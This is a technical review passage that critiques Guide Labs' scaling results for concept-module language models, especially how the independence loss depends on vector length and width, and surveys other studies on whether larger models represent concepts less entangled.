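To make the labels, the team had a language model tag about 44 million short passages and grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 33,732 concepts, such as "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". A smaller model then labelled 1.5 trillion tokens of training text. Each label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage of roughly 150 to 256 tokens, but not where.

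The concept module sits between the last layer and the output head, which turns a vector into a logit for every token. It splits the hidden state h, the last layer's vector, into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

The known part, k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ, is a sum over the labelled concepts. Each concept has a learned vector Kᵢ, and kᵢ measures how confidently the model detects the concept, from 0 to 1. The discovered part, û, has the same form but covers 101,196 concepts without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains.

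Because the output head is linear, every logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts. This would be true even if k̂ and û were random vectors, since ε makes up the difference. Training has to make the split meaningful, and it uses four losses:

1. The language-modelling loss rewards correct predictions of tokens, as in any language model. Training randomly drops some of ε, so that the model can't rely on it too heavily.
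2. The concept loss compares the detected concepts with the labels. It first combines the probabilities for the tokens in a passage into the probability that the concept occurs at least once. Two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, for example, give 0.75.
3. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between û and the part of h that the correctly labelled concepts leave unexplained.
4. The independence loss penalises covariance between k̂ and û.

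The last two losses adjust only the discovered part.

The team also used the concept loss and the independence loss as metrics, measured on text held out from training. A third metric, concept contribution, is the sum of the absolute sizes of the known and discovered contributions to a logit, divided by the total for all three parts. For the fourth, known concept alignment, a language model looks at the tokens that each concept's vector promotes most and rates from 1 to 5 how well they match the concept's name and description.

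### The sweep and the forecast

The team trained two kinds of model with the concept module. Autoregressive models predict the next token, while diffusion models fill in masked tokens, here in blocks of 64. The team trained each kind at four compute budgets, from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, with four to six model sizes per budget. The available sizes ranged from 9 million to 5.7 billion parameters, not counting the module, and from 320 to 3,840 in width. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the sweep as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets for models with the module differ by a factor of only 31.

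For each metric, the team fitted the curve

y(C) = e ± AC^(−β),

where C is compute and e is the value that the metric approaches as compute grows. They then used the diffusion models to forecast the scores of Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters and 246 times the largest budget in the sweep.

| Metric | R², autoregressive | R², diffusion | Forecast for Steerling-8B | Measured |
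|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.704 | 0.648 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 0.505 | 0.725 | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.630 | 0.522 | 0.919 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | 0.557 | 0.637 | 3.87 | 3.77 |

All four metrics improved with compute in both kinds of model. For the diffusion models, the fitted independence loss falls by about 39% with each tenfold increase in compute, and Steerling-8B did better than the forecast. But the fits only weakly constrain where the trend levels off. The 90% interval for the plateau, e, runs from 0 to 3.69 for the diffusion models and from 0 to 1.31 for the autoregressive ones. The results from the small diffusion models were therefore compatible with a plateau more than twice as high as the value the team later measured.

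### What the independence loss measures

To compute the independence loss, we take the vectors k̂ and û for B tokens and subtract the average of each coordinate. For each coordinate i of û and each coordinate j of k̂, we multiply the two values for every token and add up the products to get Sᵢⱼ. The loss is

L = Σᵢⱼ Sᵢⱼ² / (m²(B − 1)),

where m is the width, which the team writes as d. This is a rescaled version of linear HSIC.

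We might expect L to be zero when the two parts are exactly independent, but it isn't:

1. If the parts are independent and the tokens are separate draws, Sᵢⱼ is zero on average but varies by chance. Its expected square is (B − 1) Var(ûᵢ) Var(k̂ⱼ).
2. Adding these squares over all pairs of coordinates gives (B − 1) times the total variance of û times the total variance of k̂.
3. Dividing by m²(B − 1) leaves v_k v_u, where v_k and v_u are the average variances per coordinate of the known and discovered parts.

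The null baseline is therefore v_k v_u, which depends only on how much the two parts vary. Nearby tokens in a text tend to have similar vectors, which raises the baseline further. If the parts are also correlated, the expected loss is approximately

v_k v_u + (B − 1)‖C‖²/m²,

where C is the true cross-covariance matrix and ‖C‖² is the sum of its squared entries.

Multiplying both parts by c multiplies L by c⁴, because each product Sᵢⱼ grows by a factor of c² and the loss squares it. If the total cross-covariance ‖C‖² stays fixed while the model widens, the second term falls as 1/m², so it would fall 144-fold between widths of 320 and 3,840.

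Suppose a model of width 1,024 has independent known and discovered parts, with v_k = 1.5 and v_u = 1. In a second model, both parts are half as long, so their variances are a quarter as large. A third model is like the second except that both parts store the tense of the sentence, each as +1 or −1 times a vector of squared length 10. Tense then accounts for about 3% of the variance of the known part and 4% of the discovered part.

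| Version | Width | Tokens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent parts | 1,024 | 4,096 | 1.50 |
| Independent parts, half as long | 1,024 | 4,096 | 0.09 |
| Half as long, and both store tense | 1,024 | 4,096 | 0.48 |
| The same, with ten times the tokens | 1,024 | 40,960 | 4.00 |
| The same, in a wider model | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.12 |

The first model's parts are independent. The third model stores tense twice, but its loss is less than a third of the first model's. The model in the last row still stores tense twice, but its loss is almost the same as the second model's.

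Small differences in length would be enough to produce Guide Labs' results. If both parts were 8% shorter than expected in Steerling-8B, its loss would be 1.55 instead of 2.19. A 12% reduction in the length of both parts with each tenfold increase in compute would produce the whole fitted trend for diffusion models.

### Do the training settings rule this out?

All the models use RMSNorm, which rescales a vector so that its average squared coordinate is 1 and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. This may keep the size of h similar across widths, but it doesn't do the same for k̂ and û. The three parts only have to sum to h, so k̂ and û could both be long and partly cancel.

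Normalisation makes the absolute value of the loss informative. If h had an average squared coordinate of 1 and its three parts were uncorrelated, the average variances of the known and discovered parts would add up to at most 1, so their product would be at most 0.25. Steerling-8B's loss is six times that, so either its parts have larger variances than this or they are still correlated.

If the dimensions of k̂ and û grow in step with h, dividing by m² is a reasonable correction for width. The average squared correlation between coordinates then determines how far the loss exceeds its baseline. But if each concept's vector keeps the same length as the model widens, the effect of the example's duplicated tense signal on the loss vanishes, even though the signal remains just as easy to read. We would need the variances of the two parts at each model size to tell these cases apart. Reporting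 the loss relative to its value after shuffling the tokens of one part would also remove the effect of the vectors' lengths.

Batch size is less of a concern because every training run in the sweep used batches of 524,288 tokens. Steerling-8B used batches ten times larger, but if the team evaluated the loss on correspondingly larger batches, this would have raised the model's score. In Madsen and colleagues' August version, B becomes the number of masked tokens, so the loss can also change with the masking rate.

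A bigger complication is annealing, the final stage of each run, when the learning rate falls to zero. Before annealing, the independence loss in the diffusion models showed almost no trend with compute; a straight-line fit against the logarithm of compute had an R² of 0.14. Annealing lowered the loss by a factor of 3 to 10, and the R² rose to 0.80.

During annealing, the output head also stops receiving the correct concept labels, and the model keeps only the 32 strongest known concepts and 128 strongest discovered concepts for each token. The loss would fall by a factor of 3 to 10 if both parts became just 24% to 44% shorter. Removing all but 128 of the 101,196 terms in û could plausibly contribute to that shortening, even if the remaining terms are no better separated from the known concepts.

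Steerling-8B's independence loss didn't improve steadily during training either. It was near zero for about two thirds of pretraining, then rose to a peak of about 2.7 and ended at 1.91. The team describes the rise as entanglement and attributes it to heavier masking and the model's increasing reliance on its own concept predictions. But the earlier loss near zero suggests that at least one of the two parts hardly varied then, because the loss is positive even for independent parts if both vary. The rise could therefore also come from the two parts growing, which would fit the increase in concept contribution over the same period.

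A further 150 billion tokens of training reduced the loss from 1.91 to 1.55. For this stage, the team added a second penalty, on covariance between k̂ and ε, and changed several other settings. The value of 1.55 therefore came from a model trained with a different version of the loss than the models used for the forecast. However, the earlier value of 1.91 was already below the forecast of 2.19.

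### More parameters or more data?

In its August post, Guide Labs separated the effects of model size and training data by fitting

y(P, D) = e ± (A_P P^(−α) + A_D D^(−β)),

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The R² values were 0.62 to 0.94 across the metrics and model families, compared with 0.49 to 0.75 for compute alone. Some improvement is unsurprising, since the new formula has five adjustable constants instead of three. The independence loss and the concept loss responded more to parameters than to data, while known concept alignment responded more to data.

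This result makes it harder to dismiss width as an explanation, because the models with more parameters were also wider. Entanglement would fall as parameter count rises if larger models separated concepts better, but the automatic 1/m² drop would have the same effect. Training several models of the same width but different depths would help distinguish these two explanations.

Guide Labs suggests that a larger representation has more room for the known concepts and the discovered ones. But the independence loss measures statistical dependence, not directional overlap. If we rotate û and leave k̂ alone, the loss stays the same. For example, the known part could store tense along the same direction that the discovered part uses for sentiment. If tense and sentiment are independent, the loss will be at its baseline even though their directions overlap completely.

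An earlier result is harder to explain by width. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described an independence loss without the division by m², and reported that independence improved across three model sizes. The baseline of that loss grows as m² if the variance per coordinate and the batch size stay the same. If they measured independence with the same formula, greater width would have tended to hide the improvement. But the score could still have fallen because the parts became shorter. In the same experiments, concept detection accuracy stayed flat as the models grew.

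### One pair of blocks

Guide Labs' summary of the finding is that larger models separate human-understandable concepts more cleanly. However, the independence loss only compares the sum of all the known concepts with the sum of all the discovered ones. Two known concepts, such as biology and chemistry, could have identical vectors without affecting the loss.

The independence loss is also one of the quantities the models were trained to reduce. Measuring it on held-out text rules out simple memorisation, but we would still expect a larger network to do better at many of the tasks in its training objective. The result is useful for anyone who wants to train such models, but it gives little reason to expect the same trend in models without the penalty.

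Guide Labs keeps the number of concepts in the module constant, which gives larger models a further advantage. At a width of 320, there are 105 known concepts per dimension, but at 3,840 there are only 9. This design therefore can't show what happens when a wider model also represents more features.

### Does the module avoid superposition?

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* says the module "sidesteps superposition by construction" because each concept has its own learned vector. In Steerling-8B, however, 134,928 known and discovered concepts share 4,096 dimensions, so their vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. The paper defines superposition as having more directions than dimensions, and these concepts meet that definition.

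The discovered concepts are even more crowded. To save memory, the team built these concepts' vectors from a table of rank 256, so all 101,196 vectors lie in a subspace of at most 256 dimensions, whatever the model's width. By the Welch bound, the average squared cosine between pairs of them must be at least 0.0039, about 17 times the minimum if they could span all 4,096 dimensions.

The module's concept directions are parameters of the model, so we can look them up instead of searching for them with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder. That makes overlap easier to measure but doesn't remove it.

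Knowing a concept's direction is also not enough to control the concept. Before the final stage of training, adding a concept's vector at the earlier layers, at any strength, failed to activate about a third of the concepts. The team then trained the model to respond to these additions. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score for the presence of the target concept in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and the score for text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. These tests did not measure effects on other named concepts.

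### The case for the metrics

The team's main argument for a linear measure is that the output head is linear. If w is the output head's vector for a token, the known and discovered parts contribute w·k̂ and w·û to its logit. The covariance between these contributions is wᵀCw. If C is zero, the contributions to every token's logit are uncorrelated, and neither part repeats information that the other carries linearly. This holds even if the two parts are nonlinearly dependent.

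This is a good reason to penalise C, but it doesn't make the raw loss a good way to compare models. Attribution would also stay exact if C were large, because the three contributions always add up to the logit. But a large C would change how we interpret the contributions, since the same information could appear in both parts.

The other three metrics also improve, which makes it less likely that the whole pattern comes from one badly scaled score. But two of them have weaknesses. The concept loss is low even for a poor detector because most concepts are absent from most passages. If each passage had ten labels, a detector that always gave every concept a probability of 10 in 33,732 would have an average loss of about 0.0027, which is within the sweep's range of roughly 0.002 to 0.003.

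Concept contribution can be high even when the known and discovered parts mostly cancel. Suppose the known part adds 10 to a logit, the discovered part subtracts 9 and the residual adds 1. The logit is 2, and half of it comes from the residual, but the concept contribution is 95%.

Known concept alignment is the strongest supporting evidence. Its ratings rose with compute in both kinds of model, even though none of the four losses directly rewards a concept's vector for promoting words related to its name. The ratings are also some evidence about separation, because a vector that blended unrelated concepts would probably promote a mixed list of words and be rated lower. In the August fits, however, more of the improvement comes from data than from model size.

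The labels also have a large indirect effect on alignment. In a test with models of 1.5 billion parameters, the team at first supplied the correct known concepts to the output head, then did so less often. The rating reached about 3.7 when they kept supplying the concepts half of the time, but stalled near 2.6 when they phased them out completely.

### Why the theorems allow this result

Guide Labs' result is compatible with the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues because the company trained its models with labels. Guide Labs accepts the theoretical problem and uses it to argue for labels. Its *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* states that the ambiguity in separating concepts after training cannot be fully resolved without strong assumptions.

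The labels identify only the known concepts. The language-modelling, reconstruction and independence losses depend on the discovered concepts only through their total, û, so two models could divide the same û among different sets of 101,196 concepts and have the same losses. Keeping only the strongest 128 concepts favours sparse solutions, but as with sparse autoencoders, sparsity may not single out one set. Training the same model from several random seeds would show whether the discovered concepts recur.

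The team also trained autoregressive and diffusion models without the concept module, to measure its effect on their ability to predict text. These models have no known and discovered parts, so they have no independence loss. But we could use the labelled text to find directions for the same concepts in models with and without the module, at every size, and compare their overlap with that of random directions. If overlap relative to chance fell only in the models with the module, the labels and extra losses would be the likely cause. If it fell in both, ordinary training would have some tendency to separate concepts as models grow.

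## Evidence from ordinary models of different sizes

A trend toward cleaner separation with size in models trained without concept labels would support the claim better than Guide Labs' results do. Two measurements described earlier provide little support for the claim. The token vectors of wider models overlap less, but only by about as much as random directions would, and steering showed no consistent difference between models of 70 million and 2 billion parameters. Several other studies report cleaner separation in larger models, but in most of them the larger model was also wider, more accurate or trained on more data.

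In 2023, Marks and Tegmark trained linear probes on LLaMA models to tell true statements from false ones. A direction learned from one topic worked better on other topics in larger models than in smaller ones, which suggests that the larger models represented truth separately from topic. But a model can't represent a statement as true if it hasn't learned the fact, and larger models have learned more facts. That alone could improve the transfer.

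### A country that the prompt never names

The correct continuation of "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Shanghai," is "Beijing". A model might find it by first inferring the country, which is not in the prompt. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, Hong and colleagues looked for this intermediate step in Google's Gemma 2 models, using puzzles about more than 40 countries. The answer is a capital in some puzzles and a telephone calling code in others.

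The main test is an interchange intervention. For example, the team records the output of two attention heads while Gemma-2-27B solves a calling-code puzzle whose hidden country is Canada, then copies it into a run on a capital puzzle about Italy. If the heads encode the country separately from the kind of answer requested, the model should favour "Ottawa" over "Rome" and Canada's calling code. In one version of the test, the transferred country's capital rose from a typical rank in the hundreds or thousands to the top ten at least 73% of the time, and to first place more than 40% of the time.

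Gemma-2-2B has a similar group of heads, but swapping their output has a much weaker and noisier effect. Hong and colleagues conclude that increasing a model's size probably helps it separate and use concepts.

The smaller model was also much less accurate on the puzzles, and results from the 27B model alone suggest that how disentangled a model looks can depend on how well it does the task. As the number of solved examples in the prompt increased, the 27B model became more accurate, the heads had more influence on the answer, and their outputs for different countries became easier to tell apart. With only two examples, the transferred answer still ranked around 1,000th or lower in about three cases out of ten. A fairer comparison would give the 27B model few enough examples that its accuracy matched the 2B model's. The training data also differed, since Google trained the 27B model on more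 than six times as much text.

A weak effect could mean that the smaller model's heads blend the country with the kind of answer, which would be entanglement, or that they carry little information about the country. RAVEL's separate Cause and Iso scores would help distinguish these cases, but the rank of the transferred answer does not.

### Tokens and phrases in Pythia

Conklin's doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings*, compares Pythia models across their full range of sizes. Using 256,000 Wikipedia sentences, Conklin labels each vector with its token, bigram (two tokens in a row) or trigram (three in a row). Labels count as disentangled if their vectors occupy different regions of the space. To estimate this, Conklin scatters 50 random points over a sphere and measures how close each vector's direction is to each point. This gives each label a distribution over the 50 points,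 and labels with similar distributions overlap.

To compare models of different widths, Conklin splits each layer into blocks of 32 coordinates and averages the scores over blocks and layers. The smallest Pythia model has four blocks per layer and the largest has 160. Random directions overlap equally in a block of 32 coordinates however wide the model is, so this should remove most of the advantage that wider models get automatically. Bigrams and trigrams were more disentangled in larger models by this measure, and the correlation with size was statistically significant.

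Pythia models get deeper as they get wider, so Conklin also used BERT models that differ only in width or only in depth. Increasing the width of 12-layer models from 128 to 768 significantly improved the separation of bigrams and trigrams, but going from 2 to 12 layers at width 768 had no clear effect on it. Individual tokens became more entangled as either width or depth increased.

The same trade-off appears during training. In five BERT models, the vectors for different tokens first separated, then overlapped more as those for different bigrams and trigrams separated. This makes sense if a model has to represent "bank" differently beside "loan" than beside "river", because the vectors for "bank" then spread out and overlap with those of other tokens. Whether entanglement falls with scale therefore depends on which labels we choose.

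A more serious limitation is that the score compares different values of one property, such as two bigrams, rather than two properties, such as tense and sentiment. If each of the four restaurant sentences had its own label, the clean, rotated and slanted codes would all separate the labels, because each code puts the four sentences at four different points. The score therefore does not test for any of the four senses of entanglement.

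The score doesn't seem to merely reflect accuracy, although larger Pythia models also predict text better. Among 25 BERT models that differ only in their random seeds, the separation of bigrams and trigrams correlated weakly with later accuracy (0.16 on an entailment task and −0.20 on a sentiment task).

### Distances that matter for prediction

The sharpest reported contrast between small and large models comes from *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, 2026), which tested whether the distances between a layer's vectors reflect the subspace that the output step uses to make predictions. In seven Pythia models and three models from other families, the distances in the best layers matched this subspace better than they matched random subspaces of the same size, by 9 to 24 standard deviations.

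During training, Pythia models with a width of 1,024 or less gradually lost this match in their late layers, even though their loss kept improving. Models with a width of 2,048 or more kept it. The boundary lies between the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Xu traced the mismatch to a few dominant directions that drift away from the output's subspace. Removing those directions restored the match, so the small models still had the predictive structure, but other variation hid it.

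The difference is in which directions contribute most to the distances, and it doesn't involve any named concepts. A small model could fail the test even if its directions for tense and sentiment were at right angles, and a large one could pass even if they overlapped. The baseline guards against chance matches, but width and parameter count change together across Pythia, so we can't tell which one causes the difference.

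In November 2026 Xu rewrote the paper as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, and its main text no longer contrasts small models with large ones. The new version reports results for ten models, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. In all of them, changes along the 5% of last-layer directions that least affect the logits alter the model's predictions several times as much as random changes of the same length, even though they move the logits less.

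This happens because most logits belong to tokens the model would never choose. After "She poured the milk into the", the choice between "cup" and "glass" may depend on a small difference between two logits, while large changes to the logits of thousands of implausible tokens have almost no effect. The directions that least affect the logits as a whole account for a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates.

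This is a problem for any comparison of model sizes that relies on distances or angles. Xu notes that measuring how far a change moves the logits is equivalent, up to a constant, to measuring the change's length with Park and colleagues' causal inner product. Both measures count every token in the vocabulary equally, so two concepts could look well separated by either measure and still interfere in the few directions that determine the choice between likely words.

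### Adding weight changes together

Changing a model's weights instead of its activations can also cause off-target effects. In *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models*, Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard (2024) fine-tuned vision transformers separately on eight image classification tasks, such as recognising digits, cars and traffic signs. For each task, they subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. They then scaled down all eight differences and added them to the original model. If the differences don't interfere, the combined model should do each task as well as the model fine-tuned for that task alone.

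They compared a model of 86 million parameters with one of 300 million, both trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million labelled images. The smaller model's combined version kept 89.3% of the separately tuned models' accuracy, and the larger model's kept 90.8%. With a different fine-tuning procedure, the figures were 58.5% and 62.2%. For CLIP models tuned with the first procedure, they were 94.5% and 96.7%.

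Most of that accuracy doesn't depend on the weight changes. Before fine-tuning the rest of the network, the team trained a linear classifier for each task on the original model, and these classifiers alone did nearly as well as the combined model. The table shows how much of the further gain from fine-tuning remained when the team combined the tasks.

| Model | Classifier alone | All changes combined | Each task tuned separately | Share of the gain kept |
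|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k, smaller | 80.7% | 81.7% | 91.7% | 9% |
| ImageNet-21k, larger | 80.3% | 83.4% | 92.2% | 26% |
| CLIP, smaller | 86.0% | 89.6% | 92.6% | 55% |
| CLIP, larger | 90.8% | 92.6% | 95.8% | 36% |

By this stricter measure, the larger ImageNet model does better but the larger CLIP model does worse. More training data doesn't help. A model of the smaller size kept between 9% and 10% of its gain when trained on ImageNet-1k, which has about a million images, and almost the same share when trained on the larger collection.

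Hazimeh and colleagues also measured interference directly, as the fraction of predictions that change when a second task's weight difference is added to the first. They report significantly less interference in the larger ImageNet model. But the two ImageNet models come from different releases, so they may differ in training recipe as well as size. Both also learned from class labels, so they are less relevant to the claim about unlabelled training than a language model would be.

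### The same picture from different networks

Kumar and colleagues argued in 2025 that ordinary training may leave a network badly organised internally even when its output is perfect. Under their "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis, the network splits one concept into disconnected pieces and mixes it with others. Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. Some evolved on Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose which pictures to breed, while others learned to draw the same pictures by gradient descent. In the evolved network for a skull, changing a single weight can open and close the mouth. In the trained network, similar changes mostly distort the picture in ways that don't correspond to its parts.

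Locatello and colleagues' theorem already implies that networks with the same output can differ in this way. The skulls are a vivid example, but they are weaker evidence about large models. A network that draws only one skull doesn't need to learn that mouths open, whereas a language model is trained on the same concepts in millions of combinations. Visitors to Picbreeder also supplied a kind of supervision, because they could favour pictures whose offspring varied in interesting ways. The experiment didn't vary model size, so it doesn't show whether the problem shrinks or grows with scale.

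### Layers and model families

The choice of layer can change or even reverse the result of a comparison. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) represent each concept as a region of activation space, a cone around the concept's average direction that is limited to a range of vector lengths. They fit the region to 50 examples of the concept and test it on new inputs, half of which have the concept. Their disentanglement score is the fraction of inputs inside the region that have the concept, so chance level is 0.5.

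For 1,000 visual concepts, the smaller of two CLIP models scored 0.551 and the larger 0.533, averaged over layers. The larger model's lower score is slight evidence against the claim, and both scores are close to the baseline. About 94% of new examples of a concept fall inside its region, but at these scores, roughly 77% of images without the concept also do for the smaller model, and 82% for the larger. The two models also differ in depth and in how finely they divide up an image.

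The differences between layers matter more. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, concepts in text, especially those defined by particular words, became more entangled towards the later layers. In several vision models, separation instead improved sharply near the end. Suppose we compared Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48, at layer 24 of each. That layer is near the end of the smaller model but only halfway through the larger one. If both models followed the same pattern from first layer to last, the larger one would look less entangled only because we had measured it at an earlier stage.

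The effect of further training also depends on the layer. Tang and colleagues trained a CLIP model from scratch and tracked the largest cosine distance between a concept's examples and its average direction. In the final block, this distance fell from about 0.61 to 0.28, so each concept became more compact, but in blocks 2 to 8 it rose.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found a similar divergence in Pythia-1.4B, using probes that read information given in the prompt. The gap between the best layer and the final layer widened at every checkpoint, reaching 0.317. In the Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, the probes' accuracy was near chance. Comparing entanglement at those sizes means little, because the probes can read hardly any information that could be entangled.

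Model families differ as well. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) argues that scale reorganises the internal geometry models use to represent reasoning. But *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measured how closely the distances between a prompt's tokens resemble distances along a branching tree, and found that parameter count alone predicts little. The effect of size changed direction with the kind of text. In a line of models specialised for mathematics, the distances were less tree-like in the 7-billion-parameter version than in the smaller one on every kind of text. Most of the effect appeared in the first few layers and the last ones.

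Training settings can add to these differences. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), batch size affected the effective rank of the output token vectors, which is roughly the number of directions they spread across. Models from different developers seldom share such settings, so comparing two sizes from different families is a poor test of the effect of scale.

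### Why agreement between models is different

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis proposes that better models have more similar internal representations. This similarity is evidence only of statistical identifiability, not of disentanglement. Two models that both use the slanted code for tense and sentiment have identical representations, yet in each model the directions for tense and sentiment overlap. A clean model and a rotated one also have the same distances between all four sentences, although only the clean model keeps tense and sentiment in separate coordinates.

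Models agree less about which sentences are closest to each other than about distances overall. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models from several families. For each pair of models, they ranked the distances between sentences in each model and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was about 0.53 across all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 when they counted just the closest 0.5% or so of neighbours around each sentence. Models may thus agree that a sentence about football is far from one about tax, but disagree about which of two football sentences is closer to a third. Separating related concepts such as biology and chemistry is hardest, and probably depends more on these finer distinctions.

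Wu and Khosla's result is compatible with that of Gröger and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. Using corrected scores, Gröger and colleagues found stronger evidence for agreement about neighbours than for agreement about overall geometry, a pattern they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. But they measured how agreement changes as models become more capable, while Wu and Khosla compared its level at different distances within a fixed set of models.

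Some of the agreement has nothing to do with concepts. The models still had a correlation of 0.31 on lists of made-up words, compared with about 0.5 on natural sentences. Turning "The president advised the doctor" into "The doctor advised the president" for one model in each pair barely reduced the agreement, even though the two sentences describe different events. Adding or removing a negation lowered the correlation much more, from 0.43 to 0.18.

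### Which comparisons exist

The table sorts the comparisons of ordinary models by what they measured. Guide Labs measured statistical dependence across model sizes, but the table excludes its models because they were trained with concept labels. "None" marks an empty cell.

| What the study measured | Larger models better separated | No trend, or the reverse | Width, data and accuracy all controlled |
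|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate mixing | None | None | None |
| Directional overlap | None beyond chance | Liu and colleagues: token vectors, relative to random directions | None |
| Statistical dependence | None | None | None |
| Off-target effects | Hong and colleagues: countries in Gemma 2; Hazimeh and colleagues: ImageNet models | Mueller and colleagues: steering in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B; Hazimeh and colleagues: share of the gain kept in CLIP | None |
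| Separation in some other sense | Marks and Tegmark: truth across topics; Conklin: bigrams and trigrams | Conklin: single tokens in BERT; Tang and colleagues: visual concepts in CLIP | None |
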